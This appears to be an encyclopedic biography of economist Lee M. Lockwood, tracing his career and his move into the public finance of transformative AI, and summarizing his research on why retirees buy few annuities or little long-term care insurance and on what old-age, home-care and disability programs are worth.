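# Lee M. Lockwood: career and research in public finance, aging and the taxation of AI

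## Education, academic posts and the move into the economics of AI

Lee M. Lockwood is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia and a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large network of academic economists in the United States. His main field is public finance, the branch of economics that studies taxes, public spending and their effects on behavior and welfare. Within it he has written mostly about social insurance: public programs that pay people when they meet a risk such as old age, disability or illness. Since 2025 he has also worked on how governments could raise money if artificial intelligence (AI) took over most work. (Benjamin B. Lockwood of the Wharton School, who also studies taxation, is a different economist.)

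A pension or a disability benefit protects people against losses that they could not easily insure on their own. It also costs tax money, and both the benefit and the tax may change how much people work and save. Economists in Lockwood's field try to measure and compare these advantages and disadvantages. He has done this mainly for programs that serve old and disabled Americans. He has spent nearly as much effort on the related puzzle of why retirees hold on to their savings and buy so little private insurance.

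### Training and academic posts

Lockwood earned a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering and economics from Northwestern University in 2003, a master's in economics from the London School of Economics in 2004 and a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago in 2010. These dates, and most of the dates below for his posts and prizes, come from his July 2024 University of Virginia curriculum vitae, *Lee M. Lockwood*.

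His first job after Chicago was a postdoctoral fellowship in aging and health economics at the NBER, from 2010 to 2012. Northwestern then hired him as an assistant professor. That year he published his first refereed article, on annuities, contracts that turn a sum of money into an income for as long as the buyer lives. He moved to Virginia in 2017, again as an assistant professor, and became an associate professor in 2020 and a full professor in 2023. He also held visiting posts at Stanford University, at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (2016–18) and the Hoover Institution, a policy research center on the campus (2017–18).

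Six years passed between his annuity article and his next refereed one. The *American Economic Review* then published three of his papers between August 2018 and April 2019, and *Econometrica* published another in July 2022. Five refereed articles in ten years is a short list for a full professor, but economists rank both journals among the discipline's five most prestigious, and hiring and promotion committees give articles in them a great deal of weight.

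Lockwood has been connected to the NBER throughout his career. The bureau is a private nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that runs conferences and circulates working papers. Its affiliates are professors who keep their university jobs. The bureau groups them into programs by subject and into two main ranks, faculty research fellows, who are usually early in their careers, and research associates, who have tenure at their universities. Lockwood was a faculty research fellow in the aging program from 2012 to 2020 and has been a research associate in it since 2020, the year Virginia made him an associate professor. His earlier postdoctoral fellowship, unlike these affiliations, was a job at the bureau.

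Lockwood's best-known prize is the 2019 TIAA Paul A. Samuelson Award for scholarly writing on lifelong financial security. TIAA is a financial company that sells pensions and annuities, many of them to university staff. He won the award for a 2018 article in which he argued that people who want to leave money to their heirs have less reason to insure against the costs of late life. He sat on the award's selection committee from 2021 to 2023. Virginia gave him a Research Achievement Award in 2019, and its economics department gave him its undergraduate teaching award in 2023. He has taught public economics to undergraduates and doctoral students since 2012.

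Lockwood was an associate editor of the *Journal of Political Economy* from 2021 to 2024, and in 2024 he joined the board of editors of the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Several journals have given him awards for refereeing, including the *American Economic Review* in 2014.

### From aging to AI

As late as July 2024, Lockwood had no visible connection with the economics of AI. His three working papers then were about health insurance and the risk to people's consumption, the effects of Social Security across generations, and renting a home as a hedge against changes in wages. None of the articles or courses on his CV was about AI.

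Older biographies describe his work the same way. The Michigan Retirement and Disability Research Center's *Lee Lockwood*, posted while he was an assistant professor at Virginia, lists his fields as public finance and labor economics, with a special interest in how social insurance affects behavior and welfare. TIAA's *Lee Lockwood* is almost identical. It must date from between 2021 and 2023, the only years when he was both an associate professor and an editor at the *Journal of Political Economy*. An earlier version of his University of Virginia department page, also titled *Lee Lockwood*, lists the same two fields and does not mention AI.

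Lockwood's move into the economics of AI was visible by September 2025, when an NBER workshop included a paper on AI and taxation that he wrote with Anton Korinek, a colleague in the Virginia economics department. Their slides, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025), list the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) as a new affiliation alongside the university and the NBER. The university described this new research center in its announcement about the 2025 TIME list, *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People in AI*. It said Korinek was launching EconTAI with money from the College of Arts and Sciences and would work on it with Lockwood and Basil Halperin, another Virginia economist. The center's subjects were to include labor markets, productivity, inequality and growth.

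Lockwood uses a demanding definition of "transformative AI", a term with several meanings in this literature. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define it as machines that can perform essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work done by robots. They credit the term to the writer Holden Karnofsky. They also cite OpenAI's mission statement as a parallel, though it refers only to systems that outperform humans at "most" such work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) defines the term more loosely, as technology that could bring economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but faster and broader in scope. AI could meet this definition while most adults still had jobs. Korinek and Lockwood consider a world where wages may stop mattering much to the economy as a whole, although they acknowledge in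 a footnote that people might still pay for some things because a human makes them.

AI moved to the front of Lockwood's public profile after September 2025. His current University of Virginia department page, also titled *Lee Lockwood*, lists transformative AI first among his fields, ahead of public finance and labor economics, and puts the joint paper with Korinek first among his selected publications. He has also continued his older work, and the paper on health insurance and consumption risk is now forthcoming in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The page lists him as on leave, but so did the earlier version that didn't mention AI, so the leave is not evidence about his change of subject.

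In a newer biography, TIAA calls Lockwood faculty co-director of EconTAI and lists among his interests "the economics of AI, especially AI safety", the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It adds that he studies how policy can steer AI development toward good outcomes. This is a little surprising because he and Korinek treat taxation in their joint paper as a way of raising revenue. In their first footnote they exclude its use for steering innovation or for reducing the social harms and existential risks of AI, and they refer readers to other economists on those subjects. The biography may well describe research that is still under way, but so far the AI paper on his department's selected list is about funding government.

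Neither TIAA nor the university gives Lockwood's reasons for moving into the economics of AI. His CV listed no AI work in July 2024, but fourteen months later he had a joint paper on the subject and a place in a new research center. His colleague Korinek may have influenced him, since Korinek had been writing about AI for years and the two have offices in the same building, but this is a guess.

### Anton Korinek and Anthropic

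Korinek came to the subject about a decade earlier. He received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2007, after working for several years in information technology and finance. He then worked at Johns Hopkins and the University of Maryland and visited the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. His early research was on financial crises. He turned to AI in 2015, as Cole (2026) recounts in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

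Several of Korinek's other papers led up to the one with Lockwood. In 2024, he and Donghyun Suh analyzed how the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match human ability in all areas, would affect output and wages. With Megan Juelfs, he asked how a society could prepare for a time when human labor is redundant. A third paper, with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, is about steering technology toward uses that complement workers. The paper with Lockwood cites the last two. In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published a recommended grant of $109,564 for Korinek's research on transformative AI, titled *University of Virginia* (2025).

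Korinek also advises Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In June 2025 it appointed him to its new Economic Advisory Council, whose ten economists advise it on research into AI's effects on jobs and growth. Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* that Korinek took no pay, to keep his independence as a researcher. He still held the seat when the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, published his paper with Lockwood. Brookings disclosed this in an editor's note to Korinek and Lockwood's own summary of the paper, *The future of tax policy* (2026). According to the note, Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations. The note mentions no tie between the company and Lockwood.

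The disclosure matters because the paper affects what AI companies would pay in tax. Korinek and Lockwood advise governments against taxing computing hardware and other AI capital in the near term, which would benefit a company like Anthropic that needs a lot of both. But they also look favorably on taxes on AI services sold to consumers, which would fall on Anthropic's products. Both positions rest on standard tax theory, which readers can check.

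Korinek became an Anthropic employee only afterwards. In March 2026 the company announced that he was joining its Economic Research team, on leave from Virginia, to lead a project on how transformative AI could change economic activity. The team was becoming part of a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, whose launch SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on March 11, two months after the Brookings publication. By July he was head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, as Buie-Moltz (2026) noted in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*. The statement, which Korinek organized with three others, called for more research on AI's economic effects and more preparation for them. More than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates.

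### How the joint paper appeared

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* exists in several versions. Korinek and Lockwood write in the first footnote of the NBER chapter that they originally prepared the paper for the Brookings Center on Regulation and Markets and presented it at a conference for the center's authors. They thank two reviewers, Bill Gale and Matthew Weinzierl. Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, also wrote a formal response for the NBER, *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025).

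The slides of September 2025 come from the NBER's workshop on transformative AI at Stanford. The workshop's papers make up *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume that Korinek edits with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. According to the editors' introduction, Brynjolfsson opened the meeting by asking participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that such a technology exists and work out what follows for their own field. Korinek and Lockwood's tax paper likewise works through a scenario, and they say that large-scale displacement of workers is not certain. The editors also praise the chapter warmly in the introduction, but their praise should carry less weight because Korinek co-wrote the chapter.

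Korinek and Lockwood then published an essay for a wider audience on December 11, 2025, in the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford series named after the Federalist Papers. They argued for preserving governments' fiscal capacity to deal with the displacement of workers, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*. Brookings published the full working paper, dated December 30, 2025, on January 8, 2026, together with the short summary. In February the NBER issued its own version as working paper 34873, Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), and the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract. The paper is chapter 15 of the NBER volume, which the University of Chicago Press publishes.

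The Brookings paper and the NBER chapter set up the same model and share most of their sentences, but the Brookings paper gives firmer advice. NBER guidelines rule out policy recommendations, as Agrawal and colleagues mention. Korinek and Lockwood call early reform of institutions "preferable to reactive crisis response" in the Brookings paper and "an alternative to" it in the NBER chapter. They also write that "the path forward requires sequential changes" in the paper, but that "a possible path forward entails" them in the chapter. The Brookings summary is the most direct of the three and closes with five numbered recommendations, beginning with a shift from taxing labor to taxing consumption.

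## Why retirees buy little insurance: bequests, annuities and long-term care

Retirees face large financial risks from outliving their savings and from needing years of costly care. About one in five Americans aged 65 will die before 75, and another one in five will live to at least 90. More than half of 50-year-olds will live in a nursing home at some point, and a year in a private room cost about $84,000 in 2010. Yet only about 5 percent of retirees buy life annuities, and about 10 percent buy insurance for long-term care, meaning help with daily activities such as washing and dressing. Most others hold on to their savings and bear the risks themselves, which is called self-insurance. These figures come from Lockwood's *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (2018), which won him the Samuelson Award.

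Lockwood argues that many retirees buy little insurance because they have a bequest motive, a wish to leave money to others at death, which makes unspent savings valuable to them. He applied this argument first to annuities and then to long-term care insurance.

### What the two products offer

An insurer can pay annuity buyers an income for life because those who die early leave money in the pool for those who live long. Suppose interest rates are zero and half of all buyers survive to old age. An annuity at an actuarially fair price, one that just covers the expected payments, then gives each survivor $2 for every $1 paid in, compared with $1 from ordinary savings. People who die early get nothing from the annuity, but this doesn't matter to them if they care only about their own consumption.

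Real annuities are not quite fair, because the insurer's costs and profits, and the long lives of typical buyers, add a "load" of 10 to 15 percent of the premium. Standard models imply that a typical 65-year-old would give up about a quarter of her wealth for access to fair annuities, so the load looks too small to deter her. Economists call the lack of buyers the annuity puzzle.

Long-term care insurance poses a similar problem. A buyer pays premiums while healthy, about $1,200 a year for a typical policy bought at 65, and the policy later pays part of the cost of care. The most common policies around 2000 had a waiting period of one to three months, then paid at most $100 a day, roughly 70 percent of the daily price of a nursing home. On average, buyers got back 82 cents in benefits for each dollar of premiums.

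Public programs fill only part of the gap. Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, covers much of their hospital and doctor bills but little long-term care. Medicaid covers long-term care only for people whose income and wealth are low enough. In 1999 the most common state limit on a single person's assets was $2,000. Many nursing home residents reach the limit by paying for care until their savings run out, and Medicaid helps pay for about 70 percent of all residents. Anyone who wants to avoid running out of savings must either buy insurance or keep a large reserve. A person who does not care about leaving a bequest should usually prefer insurance, because she can then spend the money she would otherwise hold in reserve.

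### Annuities: a modest bequest motive and an unfair price

In his first article, *Bequest Motives and the Annuity Puzzle*, Lockwood (2012) argued that a bequest motive can explain why people annuitize none of their wealth at the prices insurers actually charge. Most economists who studied annuities had thought that such a motive could explain why people annuitize only part of their wealth, but not why they annuitize none. That is right at fair prices, where a retiree should set aside what she wants to leave and annuitize everything she plans to spend.

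The June 2009 working-paper version, also titled *Bequest Motives and the Annuity Puzzle* (Lockwood, 2009), sets out the logic with a person who reaches old age with probability p and otherwise dies after the first period. Let λ be the load, V′ the value to her of one more dollar in old age and v′ the value of one more dollar left to heirs if she dies young. Moving a dollar from savings into an annuity makes her better off only if

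(1 − p − λ)V′ > (1 − p)v′.

If the price is fair (λ = 0), she buys whenever a dollar in old age is worth more to her than a dollar bequeathed. With a load, she buys only if v′/V′, the value of a bequeathed dollar relative to one in old age, is below 1 − λ/(1 − p). If she has an even chance of surviving and the load is 10 percent, that limit is 0.8, so she should buy no annuity if she values a dollar left to her heirs at more than 80 cents of her own in old age. Someone with the same chance of surviving but no bequest motive has v′ = 0 and would still buy at a load of 40 percent.

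The limit matters because people who self-insure leave a lot of money behind whether or not they want to. Lockwood illustrates this with an older calculation by Laurence Kotlikoff and Avia Spivak, in which a 55-year-old with no annuities or bequest motive consumes only about three quarters of his wealth on average. An annuity with a 10 percent load would let him consume 90 percent. He would pay about 17 percent of his wealth for access to that annuity, but someone who valued each dollar bequeathed at 50 cents would pay only about 4.5 percent.

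Lockwood then simulated 65-year-olds who already had two thirds of their wealth in Social Security and pensions, a typical share for the middle of the distribution. Those with no bequest motive would give up 21.8 percent of their remaining wealth for access to fair annuities. Most altruists who would leave a quarter of that wealth would give up about 2 percent. At a 10 percent load, altruists in the middle and bottom of the distribution who wanted to leave a bequest of any size were likely to be better off buying no annuity.

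He also tried three bequest motives that other economists had estimated or he had fitted to their data. With no bequest motive, everyone above the poorest fifth would buy annuities at a 10 percent load. With any of the three, most people would not. In the version with medical costs, nobody would pay more than $2,730 for access to annuities except the richest tenth under one motive, who would pay about $12,300.

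*Annuity Prices and Saving Behavior in the United States* (1985) combined a bequest motive with unfair prices before Lockwood did, but it estimated loads of 18 to 33 cents per dollar even after allowing for the longer lives of annuity buyers. Lockwood showed that much lower loads are enough to explain why few retirees buy annuities, and that the bequest motive can be too weak to change saving very much.

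Other economists disagree. In *The Annuity Puzzle Remains a Puzzle*, Peijnenburg, Nijman and Werker (2010) found that retirees should still annuitize all their wealth as long as they can save out of their annuity income. Saving this way works well for someone who needs a reserve for later emergencies, but it does less for the heirs who lose the most from an annuity, those of someone who dies soon after buying it and before saving much.

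Data on who buys annuities are a bigger problem for Lockwood's theory. In his own survey data, 4.8 percent of households with children and 5.7 percent of those without owned life annuities, a very small gap if bequests are the main obstacle. Households that called an inheritance "very important" were almost as likely to own one as those that called it unimportant. *What matters in the annuitization decision?* likewise reports that most empirical studies find no average effect of bequest motives on annuitization. Lockwood replies that these are poor measures of who lacks a bequest motive, since about 55 percent of childless people also call leaving a bequest somewhat or very important. This is a fair point, but it also means that such comparisons can't do much to confirm his theory, so he needed another kind of evidence.

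### Long-term care: savings with two uses

Lockwood found it by studying savings and long-term care insurance together. By December 2011 he had a version of the paper, *Incidental Bequests* (Lockwood, 2011), which was his job market paper, the research a young economist submits when applying for jobs. The NBER working paper followed (Lockwood, 2014).

Slow spending in retirement is hard to interpret because the same savings can pay for a nursing home if the retiree needs one or go to her children if she doesn't. Insurance choices help separate these two motives for saving. A strong fear of care costs should make people save and insure more, while some bequest motives make them save more but insure less. Lockwood calls the resulting bequests "incidental" because they come from savings held against other risks, though the saver still values them. She therefore loses less by self-insuring than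 someone who would rather have spent the money.

His data came from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews more than 22,000 Americans over 50 every two years. He followed 3,386 single retirees, aged 65 or over in 1998, until 2008 or their death. Nearly four fifths were women.

Lockwood used the method of simulated moments, which chooses a model's unknown parameters so that simulated people behave as closely as possible to real ones. He first fixed what he could estimate separately, such as death rates, the chance of needing each kind of care, its cost and the price of insurance. The six remaining parameters were two for the bequest motive and one each for patience, risk aversion, how retirees see the quality of publicly paid care, and the minimum living standard they expect from public programs. For each set of values, he computed the best choices at every age and simulated 10,000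 retirees. He then compared them with the real sample on 79 statistics, 75 about wealth and four about insurance ownership from the poorest quarter to the richest, and kept the values that gave the closest match.

The bequest motive has a simple form. If a person with wealth w divides it once between her own consumption and an immediate bequest, she leaves

b* = max{0, φ(w − c_b)}.

Here c_b is a threshold, the consumption a person secures for herself before leaving anything, and φ is the fraction of the rest that she leaves. If φ is 0.9 and the threshold is $20,000, a person with $100,000 leaves $72,000, which is 90 percent of the $80,000 above the threshold. With $200,000 she would leave $162,000. The share of her wealth that she leaves rises from 72 to 81 percent, and in this sense bequests are a luxury good. The same functional form makes people less averse to risk in their bequests than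 in their own consumption, so they gain less from insuring what they leave.

The table gives the main estimates, with and without the bequest motive.

| | With bequest motive | Without | Real retirees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction left above the threshold (φ) | 0.96 | 0 | |
| Threshold (c_b) | $17,100 | none | |
| Value of next year's well-being relative to this year's | 0.84 | 0.95 | |
| Risk aversion | 4.5 | 5.0 | |
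| Distance from the data (chi-squared) | 97.3 | 185.6 | |
| Own long-term care insurance | 4.3% | 15.3% | 5.6% |

The formula describes a single division of wealth, but a real retiree has many years of consumption to pay for, so a φ of 0.96 does not mean that retirees leave 96 percent of their savings. With these preferences, many retirees would leave nothing if they could buy fair insurance.

The model without a bequest motive does worst among the rich. It predicts that 49.7 percent of the wealthiest quarter would own long-term care insurance, but only 12.5 percent did. When Lockwood fits the model only to the savings of people in the middle of the distribution, it matches those savings but predicts that about 40 percent of retirees would own the insurance, seven times the real share.

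A standard test of fit rejects the preferred model at the 5 percent level (p = 0.03), though the version without bequests fits far worse. The estimated discount factor of 0.84 also implies unusually impatient retirees. When Lockwood sets it at a more conventional 0.975, estimated risk aversion falls from 4.5 to 2.0, so the data provide little information about either number. The estimates of the bequest motive change much less, to a φ of 0.95 and a threshold of $24,800.

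One of Lockwood's simulated retirees is a healthy, single 67-year-old woman with $200,000 in savings and an income of $20,000 a year. With the estimated bequest motive, someone would have to pay her about $7,400 to accept a typical long-term care policy. Lockwood compares her with a woman who has no bequest motive but is cautious enough to save as much as real retirees do. The second woman would pay up to $97,700 for access to the same policy, on top of the premiums. Without the policy, she leaves an average of about $103,600 to heirs, although she doesn't value leaving a bequest. Buying it would let her consume about $58,300 more over her life.

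The model also predicts that 6.1 percent of retirees would own annuities, close to the 7.1 percent in the data. This supports the earlier paper because Lockwood did not use annuity ownership to choose the parameters. The version without bequests, fitted to savings in the middle of the distribution, predicts 33.8 percent.

### Medicaid, medical costs and the wish for money when in care

Medicaid is the best-known rival explanation. Jeffrey Brown and Amy Finkelstein argue that it puts an implicit tax on private insurance. Suppose a woman has $50,000 in savings and faces an $80,000 bill for care. Without insurance, she pays $50,000 and Medicaid pays the remaining $30,000. With a policy that pays $40,000, she pays the other $40,000 herself and keeps $10,000, while Medicaid pays nothing. Three quarters of her insurance benefit therefore replaces money that Medicaid would have paid.

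Lockwood accepts this argument and builds Medicaid into his model. He predicts that even if a subsidy made insurance actuarially fair, only 15.6 percent of single retirees would buy it. But Medicaid mainly deters people with modest savings, and it is hard to find any group of retirees, even among the rich, in which more than 30 percent own a policy. In *Medicaid Crowd-Out of Private Long-Term Care Insurance Demand*, Brown, Coe and Finkelstein estimate that private coverage would rise by only 2.7 percentage points, from 9.1 percent, if every state adopted the strictest asset rules that federal law allows. They point out that even strict Medicaid rules may crowd out a good deal of private insurance, so the small response does not rule out Medicaid as a major cause of low coverage. Lockwood's explanation could still account for much of the low coverage too, especially among richer retirees.

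Medical costs are another possible explanation for why retirees save, though not for why they buy little insurance. Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Jones showed in 2010 that fear of large medical bills late in life could explain why middle-class retirees spend their savings slowly. Lockwood agrees that this account fits savings in the middle of the distribution about as well as his own does. But it also implies that middle-class retirees should be the most cautious, since they are too rich for Medicaid to protect them well and too poor to absorb the cost of a long nursing home stay. Lockwood finds that a model without bequests that matches the savings of richer and poorer retirees overstates median wealth by about $29,600, or 41 percent.

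Later work has narrowed the disagreement. In *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025) estimated a model that includes couples, whom Lockwood left out. They found that most households save more for medical expenses than for bequests, but that couples and richer households, who hold most of the wealth, save more for bequests. This fits Lockwood's view of bequests as a luxury. It also gives reason not to treat bequests as the typical retiree's main reason to save, though his argument does not require that. Including couples matters a great deal because they tend to add to their wealth as they age in retirement, while single retirees slowly run theirs down (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2021, *Why Do People Save During Retirement?*).

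John Ameriks and his coauthors put more weight on people's wish to have money if they need care. In *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* (2020), they asked people how they would divide money in hypothetical situations, which separates motives that savings data alone cannot distinguish. They let the value of spending depend on health and concluded that the desire to self-insure against care costs explains a substantial part of older Americans' wealth. According to *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, an extra dollar is worth significantly more to people who receive care at home than to those in a nursing home.

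People who badly want money when they are in long-term care should also want insurance that provides it. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Long-term Care Insurance, Annuities, and the Under-Insurance Puzzle* that saving heavily for care seems at odds with the low ownership of insurance, so they measured demand for a hypothetical policy without many of the flaws of those on the market. If those flaws explain the low ownership, people could save heavily for care and still not buy insurance, even without a bequest motive.

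Lockwood tested how bad the products would have to be to explain low ownership without a bequest motive. In his model, ownership fell to its real level only if the load reached $1.67 per dollar of benefits, compared with a market average of about 22 cents, or if buyers expected a more than 75 percent chance that their policy would vanish just before they needed it. Ordinary defects are unlikely to be that serious.

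These tests do less to rule out the possibility that many retirees never seriously consider a policy. Lockwood argues that mistakes such as shortsightedness, or a belief that Medicare covers nursing homes, would reduce saving as well as insurance, so they could not explain why people save so much and insure so little. But people who dislike insurance companies or complicated contracts could avoid buying insurance without saving less. Lockwood is more confident that standard models without bequests fail than that bequest motives are the right explanation. Researchers could help settle the matter with hypothetical choices like those Ameriks and colleagues use, especially if they asked the same people about bequests, care and a policy those people understand and trust.

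The reason retirees buy little insurance matters to governments that want more people to insure, partly to reduce Medicaid spending. A subsidy that made policies actuarially fair would mostly attract richer retirees, who rely less on Medicaid, so it would probably not pay for itself. Lockwood also simulated a 25 percent tax on gifts and estates that people could avoid by buying long-term care insurance. Ownership rose to 34.5 percent, more than twice the level under the subsidy. The tax would raise ownership far less if retirees do not care much about their heirs.

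## What public programs for old and disabled people are worth

Because so few retirees insure privately, many depend on public programs when they grow old or ill, and most of these programs come with conditions. Means-tested programs pay only people with low enough income or wealth. Others provide services instead of money, or cut off anyone who earns too much. These conditions can make a dollar of benefits worth less to the recipient than a dollar of cash, but they can also direct money to the people who need it most. Lockwood has written three papers, each with a different co-author, that try to estimate these effects.

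### Old Age Assistance and older men's work

The Social Security Act of 1935 set up two kinds of old-age support. One was the pension now called Social Security, which made no monthly payments until 1940. The other was Old Age Assistance, a means-tested program that the states ran with matching federal money. In 1940 about 22 percent of Americans aged 65 and over received it. The average payment was $232 a year, about a quarter of the median wage of people in their early sixties.

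States generally topped up a person's income to a fixed level, so each dollar he earned cut his benefit by a dollar. Economists call such a rule an earnings test. Fetter and Lockwood (2018) asked in *Government Old-Age Support and Labor Supply* how many older men stopped working because of the program, and how much the earnings test reduced the value of the benefit to them.

They could study this because the states' programs differed so much. In December 1939 the most generous state paid more than thirteen times as much per elderly resident as the least generous. The complete records of the 1940 census, then newly available to researchers, gave the age, county and work status of 6.7 million men aged 55 to 74. Hardly any other program used 65 as a cutoff at the time, so if work fell more sharply at 65 in generous states than in others, Old Age Assistance was the likely reason.

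States with more generous programs also tended to be richer, so a simple comparison of states could be misleading. Fetter and Lockwood therefore compared men in counties on opposite sides of the same state border, who faced similar job markets but different programs. A state's actual payments depended on both its rules and how poor its old people were. To isolate the effect of the rules, Fetter and Lockwood applied each state's maximum benefit to the same national distribution of earnings and used only the differences in payments that this calculation predicted.

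Along the state borders, work declined with age in much the same way on both sides until 65. After that, more men left the labor force where payments were higher. Fetter and Lockwood estimate that the program lowered the labor force participation rate of men aged 65 to 74 by 8.5 percentage points, to 51 percent. The rate had fallen by 14 points since 1930, so the program can explain about 60 percent of the decline. In the 1930 census, among states that had no program yet, they found no extra drop at 65 in those that later became generous, so an older difference between the states probably doesn't explain the result.

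How much recipients lose from such a large fall in work depends on what they gave up. Suppose a man earns $400 a year but would have worked for as little as $350. If he quits to collect a benefit of $360, he loses the $50 difference between his pay and the least he would have accepted. The benefit is then worth $310 to him, or 86 cents on the dollar. A man who cannot find a job, or who would have retired at 64 anyway, loses nothing.

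Fetter and Lockwood first calculated the least that the benefits could have been worth to recipients. About 16.5 percent of men aged 65 to 74 received them, and 8.5 percent of men that age, or about 52 percent of recipients, had left the labor force because of the program. The other 48 percent of recipients would have qualified without changing their behavior, so they should have valued the money in full. Even if the benefits were worth nothing to everyone else, the average dollar was worth at least 48 cents.

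The true value was probably much higher. Among men aged 65 to 69, about half of the fall in participation came from men who had been unemployed or in government work relief. Fetter and Lockwood also estimated a model of retirement, using the size of the drop at 65 among men with different earnings. In the model, the average dollar of benefits was worth about 95 cents of money with no earnings test. The test accounted for 46 percent of the fall in work. The rest was no loss to the men, who retired earlier because the extra money meant they could afford to.

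The 95 cents measures only the value to recipients. It leaves out the harm from the taxes that paid for the program and the revenue that governments lost when men stopped working.

A more serious difficulty is the date, because unemployment was still high in 1940 and people give up little by quitting when jobs are scarce. Fetter and Lockwood reply that the program had similar effects in counties where about 5 percent of middle-aged men were unemployed and in counties where about 20 percent were. They also reran the model with the higher earnings of 1950 and the higher participation of 1930, and the average loss rose only from about 5 cents per dollar to 7. This is a good answer for a program that mainly served poor men. But people with good jobs lose more from an earnings test, so the result may not carry over to programs that cover everyone.

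Social Security had a similar earnings test in its early decades. Under cautious assumptions, Fetter and Lockwood's model implies that the program's growth can explain at least half of the 13.5-percentage-point fall in older men's labor force participation between 1940 and 1960. They think the test did recipients little harm in that case too, but they call this speculation.

### Home care: services or cash

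An in-kind transfer is public help given as a particular good or service instead of cash. Recipients would usually prefer cash, since they could spend it on the same service or on something they like better. But almost everyone accepts free cash, while a free home aide is of little use to a woman who can dress herself or whose daughter helps her. In-kind help can therefore direct more spending to people with great needs, even when the government cannot observe those needs directly.

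In *Targeting with In-Kind Transfers* (2019), Lieber and Lockwood weighed the two effects for the long-term care that Medicaid provides in people's homes. The numbers below come from the paper's final manuscript (2018).

Suppose an insurer lowers the hourly price of care by a dollar. Let h be the hours of care a person uses, and let m be the value to her of an extra dollar, relative to its average value across all the situations she might end up in. Before she knows how much care she will need, the price cut is worth

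E(h) + Cov(m, h),

where E is an average over those situations and Cov measures how far m and h rise together. The cost to the insurer is

E(h) + (p₀ − p)Δ,

where p₀ is the full price, p is what she pays and Δ is the average number of extra hours she uses because care is cheaper. The price cut is worthwhile if the targeting gain, Cov(m, h), exceeds the distortion cost, (p₀ − p)Δ.

Suppose she is equally likely to need no care or 20 hours a week, and that m is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The price cut saves her $10 a week on average, but it is worth $12 to her because the savings come when she is short of money. The cut is worthwhile if the insurer spends less than $2 a week on extra hours.

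To estimate the distortion cost, Lieber and Lockwood used the Cash and Counseling experiments, which Medicaid programs in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey began in 1998. The programs randomly assigned half the participants to the usual free care from an approved agency and offered the other half a budget of roughly equal cost and help managing it. Participants had to spend the budget on care but could pay relatives, who were often already helping them for free, so the budget was close to cash.

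Among the 2,440 participants aged 65 and over with usable data, those assigned to free agency care used 14.2 hours of professional care a week, and those assigned to budgets used 6.9. Lieber and Lockwood estimate that each extra dollar in the hourly price reduces use by 1.8 hours. At that rate, someone who uses 14 hours when care is free would use none at a price of about $7.80. The value of an hour to her falls steadily from about $7.80 for the first to nothing for the last, so all 14 are worth about $54 to her, or 28 percent of the $192 Medicaid paid for them.

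The official evaluators found that people with the budgets were more satisfied with their care and their lives, and that their health was similar or better. Many states later made their home care benefits more flexible.

The case for in-kind care depends on how unequal people's needs are. In a 1999 national survey, 63 percent of older people disabled enough to qualify for home care used no professional care at all, while the top 5 percent of users had someone with them around the clock, at a cost of about $131,000 a year. In the Arkansas experiment, free agency care cost an average of $133 a week per person, but the 5 percent who used the most received $843 worth. Budgets hardly varied with the amount of professional care people used, even though Medicaid based them on individual medical assessments.

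Lieber and Lockwood then compared programs that all cost $7,150 a year per eligible person. They modeled someone with an income of $15,000 who knows she will qualify for help but not how much care she will need. The best program pays 87 percent of the price of care and gives out the remaining money as cash. Recipients value what they get from it at only 49 percent of its cost. Even so, someone who received only cash would need another $6,416 a year to be equally well off. Free care is somewhat worse than the best program but still better than cash by $5,265.

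These gains depend heavily on how much people dislike risk. Lieber and Lockwood set the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the standard measure, at 3. When they lower it to 1, the best subsidy falls to 35 percent and the gain over cash falls to $133. But at that level even perfect insurance would be worth only $1,215, so the risk of needing home care would hardly be worth insuring. They argue that in-kind care does well whenever that risk matters.

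That is reasonable, but it is unclear how much the risk matters. Lockwood's own estimates differ. He put the number at 4.5 or 2.0 for single retirees, depending on their patience, and he and Fetter estimated 1.3 from men's retirement decisions in 1940. The gain also falls to $2,554 if people face half as much variation in their need for care as the survey suggests, which is possible because some of them can foresee their needs. The experiments provide good evidence that recipients value free agency care far below its cost, but the evidence that it is still better than cash is weaker because it comes from the model.

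### Disability insurance for more than ill health

Old Age Assistance later became Supplemental Security Income, which now also supports disabled people of working age who have little money. Social Security Disability Insurance covers disabled people with a sufficient work history. Together, the two programs pay about $200 billion a year to nearly 13 million Americans. Critics say many recipients are not ill enough to deserve the money. In *Beyond Health*, Deshpande and Lockwood (2022) asked what the benefits paid to these recipients are worth.

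Ill health is only one reason someone may be unable to earn a living. A man with a bad back may manage well until his factory closes and nobody else will hire him. The programs' rules partly allow for this, since officials consider an applicant's age, education and work experience as well as his health. If recipients with milder conditions have mostly had other kinds of bad luck, the programs are insuring them against it.

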